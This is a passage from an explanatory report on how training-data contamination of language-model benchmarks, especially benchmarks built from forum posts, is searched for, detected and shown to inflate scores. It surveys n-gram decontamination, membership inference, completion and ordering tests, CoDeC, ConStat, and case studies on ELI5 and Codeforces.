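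A second check can reduce such false alarms. For the small model in *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), the developer rejected a training text only if it shared a 13-token run with a test question and the two also had a long enough sequence of tokens in common, in the same order but with gaps allowed. The edited roommate post would still get through. Nineteen of its 20 words match the original in order, but the two share no 13-word run, so the developer would never apply the second check.

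### Why forum posts are hard to match

People edit their posts, so a corpus and a benchmark may have saved different versions of the same post. Benchmark makers also change the text when they clean it, as O'Brien did by cutting edits that revealed the ruling. In mathematics problems, one site may store formulas as typesetting code and another as images.

Quotations cause both false alarms and missed leaks. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at what kinds of text several tests share with the Pile. For a test made from comments on news sites, the matches were probably news stories quoted in both the comments and the corpus. Such a match is a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether the model has seen the comment. But a forum reply that quotes the question and then answers it is a real leak, even in a corpus like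 Dolma that stores posts and replies separately. A search will find it only if the quotation is at least n words long.

Stock phrases can be longer than the n-grams used in a search. Zhang and colleagues found "where B is the area of the base and h is the height" in both the Pile and the MATH test. Websites add their own stock phrases. One of the most common ten-token runs that Elazar and colleagues found in C4 comes from the notice "You can follow any responses to this entry through", and it appears about 784,000 times. If a benchmark item included this notice along with a forum post, it would match hundreds of thousands of unrelated pages.

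Older corpora keep posts that users have since deleted, so a post missing from a recent crawl may still be in the older crawl a model was trained on.

Answers are also harder to search for than questions. The number 42 or the verdict "NTA" appears in a great many documents, so people usually search for the question and then check whether the answer is nearby. A search of Dolma for a typical r/AmItheAsshole post would find an exact match for the story without the verdict.

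### Searching 46 terabytes

Rescanning a web-scale corpus for every new test would be very slow, so search tools index the corpus and look up each test in the index. Elazar and colleagues used Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine whose index is about twice the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index size to 44% of the text, which made it possible to index 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine.

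The method starts from a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted endings are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. Endings that begin with the same letters are always next to each other, so to count the occurrences of "ana", a program only has to find where the block of those endings starts and stops. Here the block contains *ana* and *anana*, so the count is two.

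A full suffix array is several times larger than the text, so Xu and colleagues used an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. Their index keeps every 32nd entry of the array and a compressed rearrangement of the text, from which the program can work out the other entries. The program looks up a phrase from its last character to its first, narrowing the block of matching entries with each character. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character phrase in the 17-terabyte version of DCLM took 25 seconds.

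To check a test question, Xu and colleagues took a run of 50 characters from the start of each word and calculated

η = (runs that appear at least once in the corpus) / (all runs in the question).

Xu and colleagues called a question clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between. All nine such runs in the roommate post contain the word "hid", so if the corpus held only the edited version, η would be zero and the post would count as clean. The search is also case-sensitive, and they acknowledge that it may miss copies with minor differences.

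They applied this to 24 benchmarks and now post results for newer web crawls on a public page, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. Some of its percentages of dirty questions are:

| Test | DCLM (text to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 40.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
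| MATH-500 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rates jump from month to month because each crawl collects a different selection of pages, and a single uploaded dataset can contain a whole test. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a rate of 40% is 12 of them. The rate for AIME 2024 in DCLM is zero because students took the exam after that corpus ends.

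Low rates are only weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. SWE-bench Verified shows almost no contamination here, yet OpenAI dropped it because of contamination. Its tasks come from bug reports and fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub. Model developers often collect code directly from GitHub, so a search of a general web crawl can miss material that models trained on.

Xu and colleagues traced examples of dirty questions back to web pages and found four ways in which they had got there:

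- *The benchmark itself came from the web.* The AIME 2024 problems were on the Art of Problem Solving site, and in the example they show, the correct answer was on the page too. A SWE-bench task turned up on a site that records proposed code changes, without its answer.
- *Someone built another test or quiz from the benchmark.* Most of the dirty GSM8K questions came from a dataset that gives them deliberately faulty solutions, to test whether models can spot the errors.
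- *A blog post or paper quoted a question as an example.* This happened to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.
- *The benchmark and a web page happened to contain the same question.* One MMLU question was also on a site of multiple-choice exercises.

A forum benchmark has the first problem by design, and the others can add to it once the test is published.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the answer appeared with each dirty question. In the January 2025 crawl, the question and its exact answer appeared together in 58% of cases, and the question appeared without an answer in 30%. But they gave the model only about 400 characters on either side of one matching run. The accepted reply on a forum page is often further down, so some of the questions counted as having no answer may have had one.

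### How a developer cleans its data

Developers use the same kind of matching for decontamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one example in unusual detail.

The K2 team adapted a tool that the Allen Institute for AI had built for its *Olmo 3* (2025) models. The Allen Institute had concentrated on a late stage of training, because models best retain data from near the end. The K2 team scanned all its training data and looked for matching sequences of eight tokens, rather than the tool's default of five, to avoid matches on short phrases.

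Their program splits each test item into a question, an answer and any passage to read. When it finds an eight-token match in a training document, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare runs of tokens count for more than common ones, so stock phrases are less likely to cause false matches. Short items have to match more closely than long ones, so the program might miss an edited copy of a short post. If the score is 0.85 or higher, the program deletes the whole document. A document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also has the answer, so some of these documents may stay in the training data.

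The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. It deleted 88,625 documents from the data it had finished cleaning. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. Another 6,593 matches were problems from the programming sites Codeforces and LeetCode, and none were from the 2025 AIME. Most of the matches were nearly exact copies, which the method is good at finding. The developers state that it won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

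NVIDIA went further with its post-training data, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It used two similarity measures to select possible matches, including semantic duplicates, and a language model to confirm them. It removed 20,671 training samples, which were only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of the benchmark questions. In K2's case, too, at most 0.026% of the documents in each dataset were contaminated. Testers need to know the share of test questions affected, which can be far larger than the contaminated share of the training data.

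### Tests that didn't exist yet

Even a perfect search for K2's 208 benchmarks would not protect a test that someone builds from old threads in 2027. By then, deleting those threads from the corpus would not change the trained model.

A developer's list of tests to search for can also omit tests that already exist. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro removed overlap with four of their own test sets from their training data. After training, they checked the public benchmarks on which they had scored the model and found that four of these still overlapped with the data. The trillion-token corpus in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) was released without decontamination, so anyone who trains on it has to decontaminate it themselves.

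A developer could protect future forum benchmarks by leaving the whole forum out of the training data, but would then lose the explanations that made it worth collecting. The developer could instead keep the forum and search the corpus again when a new test appears. The tester can then drop the matching questions and recalculate the score, as *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* does for its models. This might leave very few questions in a benchmark built from old threads on a popular subreddit. The method also requires access to the corpus, which most developers don't release.

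### Who reports overlap?

Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. The public could learn something about overlap between training data and tests for nine of the developers. Four of these had released their training data, and the other five had published how they measured the overlap and what they found, or had removed overlapping text before training. Three of the nine provided information only after the researchers contacted them.

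Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap. Islam and Zaman (2026) found the same for all 41 model releases they audited in *What Carries Forward?*. The difference between their count of none out of 41 and Zhang and colleagues' earlier nine out of 30 doesn't show that disclosure declined, because Islam and Zaman used a much stricter standard. They gave no credit to developers who checked only some of the benchmarks they reported results on, whereas Zhang and colleagues accepted open training data as sufficient.

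Some developers now disclose more than they used to. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found no overlap analysis for NVIDIA's main model or for Anthropic's. NVIDIA now publishes the figures above, and Anthropic included a section on decontamination in a model report in early 2026. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, some leakage is inevitable even after decontamination.

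These disclosures are hard to compare because developers choose their own n, threshold and unit of text. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to use a standard procedure, but few were interested. Pressure on developers may be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one public model could write out 96% of a programming test with its reference solutions, and it calls for decontamination reports to become standard.

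Zhang and colleagues ask developers to report overlap for the tests on which they publish results. Even if every developer complied, the makers of new forum benchmarks would gain little, because developers wouldn't yet have published results on those benchmarks. The makers would need to search each developer's corpus for their questions, as anyone can already do with the open corpora in Infini-gram mini. None of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the audit's criterion for outside access to the data.

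## Can contamination be detected when the training data is secret?

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can still test the model for contamination, using methods that depend on how much access they have. Some methods need the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can compute this for an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), but the makers of closed models often withhold it. Other methods need only the text the model generates, or only its benchmark scores.

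### Looking for improbable words

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. One approach is to measure the probability the model assigns to the whole text, since pretraining on a text raises that probability. This can mistake predictable posts for training data, because every model assigns them a high probability, including models that weren't trained on them.

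Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to get round this by looking only at the words that the model found hardest to predict. An unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while a seen text should contain fewer. For a text x, their method computes

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. If the result is above some threshold, the tester concludes that the model has seen the text. A setting of k = 20 worked best.

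The post about the roommate and the cat food box has 20 words, each treated here as one token. With k = 20, only the four least probable words count. If these are "leftovers", "hid", "labelled" and "cat", and a model that has not trained on the post gives them probabilities of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, the score, which is the average of their logarithms, is about −5.0. A model that has partly memorized the post might give the same words 10%, 5%, 5% and 8%, for a score of about −2.7.

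Researchers usually rate such methods by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On WikiMIA, a test collection that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles about events, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72. It did better on longer texts and larger models.

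The seen articles in WikiMIA date from before 2017, and the unseen ones from 2023 or later. Older models therefore can't have trained on the unseen articles, but a detection method could do well just by telling old articles from new ones.

### When seen and unseen texts come from the same period

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the difference in age. They tested the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, comes with a held-out part that the models never trained on. Seen and unseen texts therefore come from the same sources and the same years. One of the sources is the forum Hacker News. For comparison, they also repeated the Wikipedia test with unseen articles written from August 2023 onwards. The AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, were:

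| Method | What it measures | Hacker News, same period | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, newer unseen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | average loss per token | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | loss minus another model's loss | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | the least probable tokens | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Zlib | loss relative to how far the text can be compressed | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
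| Neighbourhood | loss compared with that of slightly altered copies | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.626 |

A test with an AUC of 0.533 is almost useless for judging a single forum post. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen posts follow bell curves of equal width. Their centres are then only about 0.12 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that flags 5% of unseen posts will flag about 6.3% of seen ones. If half the posts were in the training data, a flagged post has a 56% chance of being one of them, compared with 50% for a post picked at random.

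Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for these results. Models usually train on an enormous amount of text, most of it about once, so one document has little effect on them. Unseen texts also share many phrases with the training data. In the Pile's medical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences in an average unseen text also appear in the training data. Forum posts have stock phrases too, such as the explanation that the author is using a throwaway account.

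Membership inference worked better on models trained on the same data several times, so it might work better on a thread with many copies. But copies of forum threads tend to differ, and small changes make these methods less reliable. Duan and colleagues replaced one token of each seen text with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, the reference method flagged fewer than 1% of these altered texts. People don't edit posts by inserting random words, but when the researchers instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the method still flagged only 4% to 8% of the texts. If a benchmark maker tidies up a post from the training data, the method could therefore be less likely to flag it than a post the model has never seen.

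Forum posts can also cause false alarms because people mostly write them in everyday language. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to classify unseen texts as seen when they consist of common words.

### Classifiers that never query the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how much of the apparent success came from differences between the texts. They built simple classifiers that never query a language model. On WikiMIA, they trained one on the words in 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. It found 94.7% of the articles the language model had seen, while wrongly flagging 5% of those the model had not. At the same error rate, the best published membership inference method had found 43.2%, and checking only whether the latest date in an article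 fell before 2023 found 52.3%.

Their classifiers beat the best published result on all eight collections they examined. On one, the texts being compared differed in age by only a month, and the margin was tiny. But even one month changes what people write about. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting code used for a conference with a deadline that month. Forum posts would have the same problem. Someone trying to tell r/AmItheAsshole posts from 2019 and 2021 apart could do well just by looking for arguments about lockdowns.

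A high AUC on such a collection is therefore no evidence that membership inference methods detect anything besides the age of a text, although they may do so. Researchers still use these collections. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a new method on WikiMIA, but also on the collection from Duan and colleagues. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs for Min-K% across five models of 0.56 to 0.62, depending on text length, and 0.53 to 0.58 when the texts are paraphrased.

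Later work found two ways to do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It is much more expensive because it requires training many reference models for comparison. It worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly afford to use it on a leading model and would also need suitable training data.

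A less demanding approach is to pool many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester has multiple documents. A forum benchmark has many. If the scores of different posts are independent, averaging the scores of n posts makes the gap between the bell curves for seen and unseen posts √n times as wide, relative to their spread. An AUC of 0.533 for single posts then becomes about 0.80 for averages of 100 posts and above 0.99 for averages of 1,000.

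But pooling also amplifies every other difference between the two groups of posts, so the tester needs a second set that the model definitely hasn't seen and that matches the first in age, topic and style. When the corpus is secret, usually only posts written after the training cutoff are certain to be unseen, and these are newer than the first set.

### Asking the model to finish a post

A completion test gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether the model continues with the original words. The test needs only the model's written output, so it works on closed chatbots.

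In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) added a hint to the prompt by naming the benchmark and saying whether the item came from its training or test part. The prompt then gives the beginning of the item, with its label if there is one, and asks the model for the rest word for word. They tried ten items from each part and had GPT-4 compare the completions with the originals. They called a part contaminated if it had at least one exact match or two near-exact matches.

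Golchin and Surdeanu ran their method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with seven datasets, and their best version agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases. But the experts judged only the models' output and couldn't inspect the secret training data, so this agreement rate isn't the method's accuracy. In a separate check, they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, and the method flagged all three.

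Short items are weak evidence of contamination. In one example, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and GPT-4 correctly supplies the sentence "The cat waited at the top," which a model could easily guess. A second prompt left out the benchmark's name to test how much that hint helps, and GPT-4 then wrote a different sentence.

Naming the benchmark helps only if the model has seen the benchmark file. A model that has read only the original threads doesn't associate them with the name of a test created later. For forum questions, a tester can leave out the name and use a longer piece of the post. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a version of this method for mathematics. The researchers gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question, then checked whether they filled in the missing words and whether they gave the right final answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed strong signs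 of contamination on three tests of competition problems, including AIME 2024, whose problems are on the Art of Problem Solving site.

The second check can separate recall from ability, because mathematical skill can't produce the right answer when the missing part contains a number that the solution depends on. It doesn't work for crowd verdicts, because there are so few possible verdicts that a model will often guess correctly, as O'Brien's word counter did.

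A long completion doesn't prove that the model trained on an exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could write when given the first. They removed every exact copy of them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of the sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter matching pieces elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern that the model could continue, such as counting. When a stricter filter removed partial matches too, only about 1% of the sequences could still be completed.

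For a forum benchmark, the near-duplicates hardly weaken the evidence, since a slightly edited repost is contamination too. Stock text is a bigger problem. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment with another model, and many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. A tester should therefore choose a distinctive passage from the poster's own story rather than a notice that a bot adds to every thread.

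A convincing completion of the story doesn't show that the model has learned the verdict, because a corpus like Dolma stores posts and comments separately. A failed completion is even less informative. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model can retain some memory of a text without being able to write it out. Safety filters may also stop a chatbot from reproducing text.

### Testing for the order of the questions

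In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) sought a method with a known rate of false alarms. Their approach relies on the order of questions in a benchmark usually being arbitrary. A model should therefore assign the published order no higher probability than any other unless it has seen the file, in which case it may have memorised which question follows which.

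In its simplest form, the test works like this. Join all the questions in their published order and compute the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Then shuffle the questions m times and do the same for each shuffled version. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, then b = 0 and p = 1/100. Without contamination, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. If nine shuffles were more probable, p would be 10/100, which is weak evidence of contamination.

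With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. To get smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero.

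Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a corpus to which they had added ten test sets. The group version of their test gave p-values below one in ten billion for every set with ten or more copies, but it missed all three sets that appeared only once. In further runs, reliable detection required around four copies.

The order in which a benchmark lists forum threads usually exists only in the benchmark file. A model trained on the original threads encountered them scattered among billions of other documents, in an unrelated order. It may have memorised every question and answer, and the ordering test would still find nothing. Of the four degrees of exposure, the test can detect only the last, in which the model was trained on the finished file. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out contamination through a benchmark's sources.

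Forum benchmarks could also cause false alarms. If a benchmark lists posts by date, neighbouring posts may discuss the same events, and a model could assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. Benchmark makers can prevent this by shuffling their questions before publishing them, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

### Adding an example from the same dataset

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC, a method that measures how a model's predictions change when another item from the same dataset comes first.

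Suppose a tester puts a different r/AmItheAsshole post in front of the roommate post. If the model wasn't trained on the subreddit, the extra post shows that the text will be an informal story about a quarrel, ending with a question about who was wrong, so the roommate post becomes more probable. If the model was trained on thousands of such posts, one more adds no information. It may even interfere with the model's recall of the roommate post and make that post less probable.

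For each item x, CoDeC computes

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone.

The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. The method needs token probabilities, but it doesn't need a reference model or a separate threshold for each model. About 100 items are enough for a stable estimate.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. The datasets the models had trained on, which included text from Hacker News, Reddit and Stack Exchange, mostly scored close to 100%. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached about 60%. The highest were Amazon reviews, news articles and an old book, all of which resemble text in the training data. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. CoDeC distinguished seen from unseen datasets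 with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

That figure doesn't show that CoDeC can tell seen forum posts from unseen ones. The unseen datasets included benchmarks, books and a computer's log file. None consisted of new posts from a forum whose older posts the model had trained on, which a forum benchmark may contain. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the CoDeC score also became very high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. New posts from a subreddit the model had trained on could therefore score high too.

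But familiarity with a type of question doesn't always produce a high CoDeC score. One Qwen2.5 model scored 100% on the training part of GSM8K, which its developers had deliberately trained it on, but only 27% on the test part, which they had tried to keep out of its training data by removing overlapping questions. Still, until somebody tries CoDeC on old and new posts from the same forum, a high score on a forum benchmark is best read as a sign that the model knows this kind of text well. That familiarity matters if the reference answers are crowd verdicts, because it can help the model predict them.

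CoDeC also has trouble with some models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept trying to end the text and switch to reasoning or chat. The largest models had very low scores. Zawalski and colleagues think this is because large models rely less on memorisation. The method may also be less sensitive for them, since the largest model with known training data had 56 billion parameters.

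### Comparing scores with those of other models

The methods so far look for traces of a text, but the size of a trace is a poor guide to how much the score has gone up. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead defines contamination by its effect, as performance on a benchmark that doesn't carry over to similar questions. This is closer to measuring how inflated a score is than to detecting whether the model has seen the text, and it requires only the ability to run the tests.

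ConStat compares the benchmark with a reference benchmark of similar questions. A straight comparison of the two scores would be misleading if one set of questions is harder. The tester therefore runs a group of other models on both and fits a curve showing what score on the original usually goes with a given score on the reference. If S is the measured score on the original and H is the score that the curve predicts, the estimated effect is

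δ = S − H.

In the researchers' example, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models at that level get about 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so δ is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions gives a margin of error.

The result depends on the choice of reference benchmark. If it consists of reworded versions of the same questions, δ measures how much the model depends on the exact wording. If it consists of new questions of the same kind, δ also captures recall that survives rewording. The result is hardest to interpret when the reference is a different benchmark for the same skill. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its score on another mathematics test predicted, but Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the other test didn't allow written reasoning.

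To test ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned models on benchmark questions. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models. The next-best method, Min-K%, detected 70%, even though the researchers had tuned it on questions they knew were clean. ConStat's estimates of the effect of contamination were also close to the true values. These models had trained directly on the test near the end of their training, so contamination from scattered forum threads would probably be harder to detect.

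Forums also create a problem with the comparison group. Suppose every model recalls the answers to 20% of the questions in a forum benchmark and to none in the reference benchmark, and the two are equally difficult. A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 68% on the forum questions. Every other model at its level does the same, so the curve predicts 68% and δ is zero. If only one model had trained on the threads, the curve would predict 60%, and ConStat would detect the extra eight points. ConStat therefore measures how much more a model gains than other models do. That is enough for ranking models, but all the scores may still be inflated. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and try to reduce it by testing each reference model against the others and leaving out suspicious ones.

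A reference benchmark for crowd verdicts is also hard to make. A language model can invent new mathematics problems with checkable answers, but there is no crowd to judge the quarrels it invents.

### Reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models that answer directly or continue a text, but the leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods, including Min-K%, on reasoning models they had deliberately contaminated. They found that detection was unreliable, and that for models that could already reason well before the contamination, nearly all the methods did about as well as random guessing on every benchmark, although the contamination had raised the scores considerably.

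All ten methods score individual questions, so the finding doesn't directly apply to the ordering test, CoDeC or ConStat, which test a whole benchmark. But it does mean that a detection method that worked on older models may not work on current ones.

### What a positive or a negative result justifies

A result should change a tester's mind only as much as the method's error rates allow. After a positive result, the odds of contamination are

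earlier odds × (share of contaminated cases flagged) / (share of clean cases flagged).

For Min-K% on a single Hacker News post, the earlier calculation gives 6.3/5, or about 1.3. That moves even odds only to 1.3 to 1, too little to support a conclusion about the post. A long, exact completion of an unusual story is far stronger evidence of exposure, since it almost never happens unless the model has trained on the post or something very close to it. The model's score may still be accurate, however. A clearly positive ConStat result is evidence that the score is too high, but the cause could be a forum thread, a copied benchmark file or a difference between the two tests.

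For a negative result, both shares in the fraction are the shares that the method did *not* flag. If a model was trained on the threads but not on the benchmark file, the ordering test flags it no more often than it flags a clean model. The two shares are then equal, so the fraction is 1 and the negative result is no evidence that the model is clean.

Two contamination tests gave opposite results for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and they could both be correct. Oren and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the order of the questions in GSM8K (p = 0.507). Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that its GSM8K score was about eight points higher than its performance on new questions of the same kind would predict (p = 0.0015). The model might have trained on scattered or reworded copies of the questions, or on very similar practice problems. None of these would have taught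 it the order, so someone who ran only the ordering test might have trusted the score.

A tester who can't get token probabilities from a closed reasoning model can use only completion tests and ConStat. A negative ConStat result can support the claim that the model's score on a forum benchmark is no more inflated than those of comparable models, within the margin of error. Neither method can rule out that the model was trained on the threads.

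## Which scores on forum questions have been shown to be inflated?

A score is inflated if the model did better because it had seen the questions. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the model's score on those questions with its score on similar ones it hadn't seen. They have tried this with several well-known tests built from public sites, but only some could estimate how many points the exposure added.

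### ELI5: the same questions on both sides of the split

ELI5, a dataset from 2019, tests whether a model can write a paragraph-long answer. Its questions and replies come from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask how things work and get answers in plain language. In the version discussed here, researchers train their systems on 272,634 questions and score them on a validation set of 1,507 and a test set of 600.

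In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that retrieved passages from Wikipedia and used them to write its answers. It reached the top of the public leaderboard. But when they replaced the passages with random ones, its score on ROUGE-L, which measures how far the words of an answer match a reference answer in the same order, fell only from 24.4 to 24.2.

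One reason was that the system had already trained on differently worded versions of most of the questions. For each of 300 validation questions, Krishna and colleagues retrieved the seven most similar training questions and had crowd workers compare them. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one training question asked approximately the same thing. ELI5's makers had tried to remove repeats by comparing words, but this misses rephrased questions, which are common on forums. The 81% is a rough figure, because the workers often disagreed. A program trained to recognise paraphrases found them for only 44% of the validation questions, though it missed many that were worded very differently.

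This leakage is inside a dataset, so it would have occurred even if no pretraining corpus contained Reddit. In fact, the researchers had used books published before 1919 to pretrain the part of the system that wrote the answers.

The effect on scores is less clear than the leak:

| Score on the 300 questions | Paraphrase in training data | No paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: right article ranked first | 14.0 | 5.3 |
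| Retrieval: right article in the top five | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Answer: words shared with the reference (F1) | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Answer: ROUGE-L | 24.3 | 24.8 |

The system was better at finding the right Wikipedia article for repeated questions than for questions without a paraphrase, but its answers to both scored about the same. Only 53 questions had no paraphrase, too few for small differences to mean much. When the researchers instead used the paraphrase program to divide the whole validation set, answers to repeated questions scored higher, but by less than one point.

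The leak may have improved the answers in ways that these scores couldn't detect, because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of quality here. Pasting the question five times scored 20.0, and copying the longest answer to one of the seven similar training questions scored 21.1. Both scores were higher than those of the same two published systems. Human judges preferred the replies from Reddit to the system's answers by 68% to 14%, although the system had the higher ROUGE-L score.

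Leakage in ELI5 is therefore well documented, but there is little evidence that it inflated answer scores. The leaderboard results are now outdated because they come from small systems trained specifically for this task.

### Codeforces and Project Euler: popularity helped only before the cutoff

Codeforces hosts programming competitions and publishes contestants' solutions afterwards. Project Euler sets mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. Each puzzle has a short answer, usually a single number. Users of both sites post their solutions on GitHub. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, software engineer Horace He reported that the model had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

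In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues followed up such informal tests with about 8,100 Codeforces problems and 840 from Project Euler. They counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem, as a rough measure of how many copies a model might have read. They then estimated how well this count predicted success on problems of equal difficulty, separately for problems released before and after the models' September 2021 training cutoff.

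The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that GitHub mentions made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that a model did better on problems with more mentions.

| Test and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5 | 1.025 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.478 | no usable estimate |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5 | 1.277 (not significant) | no usable estimate |

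Mentions have a small effect on GPT-4's Codeforces results. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of passing a test case, one more unit on the logarithmic scale of mentions would raise that chance to about 51%. The same increase would raise a 50% chance of answering a Project Euler problem correctly to about 60%.

On Codeforces, GPT-4 did no better on widely copied problems than on others when the problems came from after its training cutoff. It should have done better if people tend to copy problems that are easier than their official difficulty rating suggests. This makes the study much better evidence of inflated scores than a drop in scores after the cutoff, which could just mean that the newer problems are harder.

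There are still reasons for caution. The newer problems had less time to accumulate mentions, so the count may measure their popularity less well. The analysis also treats every test case as a separate trial, but one bug can make a program fail many tests, so the results are probably less certain than they look. In a direct check of memory, the models were no better at giving the titles of problems mentioned often on GitHub. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some unknown factor might affect both exposure and success.

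For Project Euler, the comparison fails because neither model solved any problem from after the cutoff, which left no variation for popularity to predict. But these puzzles usually need a program, and the researchers asked for only the final answer from models that couldn't run one. Recall is therefore a plausible explanation for at least some of the correct answers.

The Codeforces result is good evidence that GPT-4 benefited from exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained. Both models are now obsolete, and newer ones no longer score zero on new puzzles. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, let models run code on 20 of the latest Project Euler problems, and GPT-5 solved 55% of them.

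### Art of Problem Solving: lower scores on newer questions

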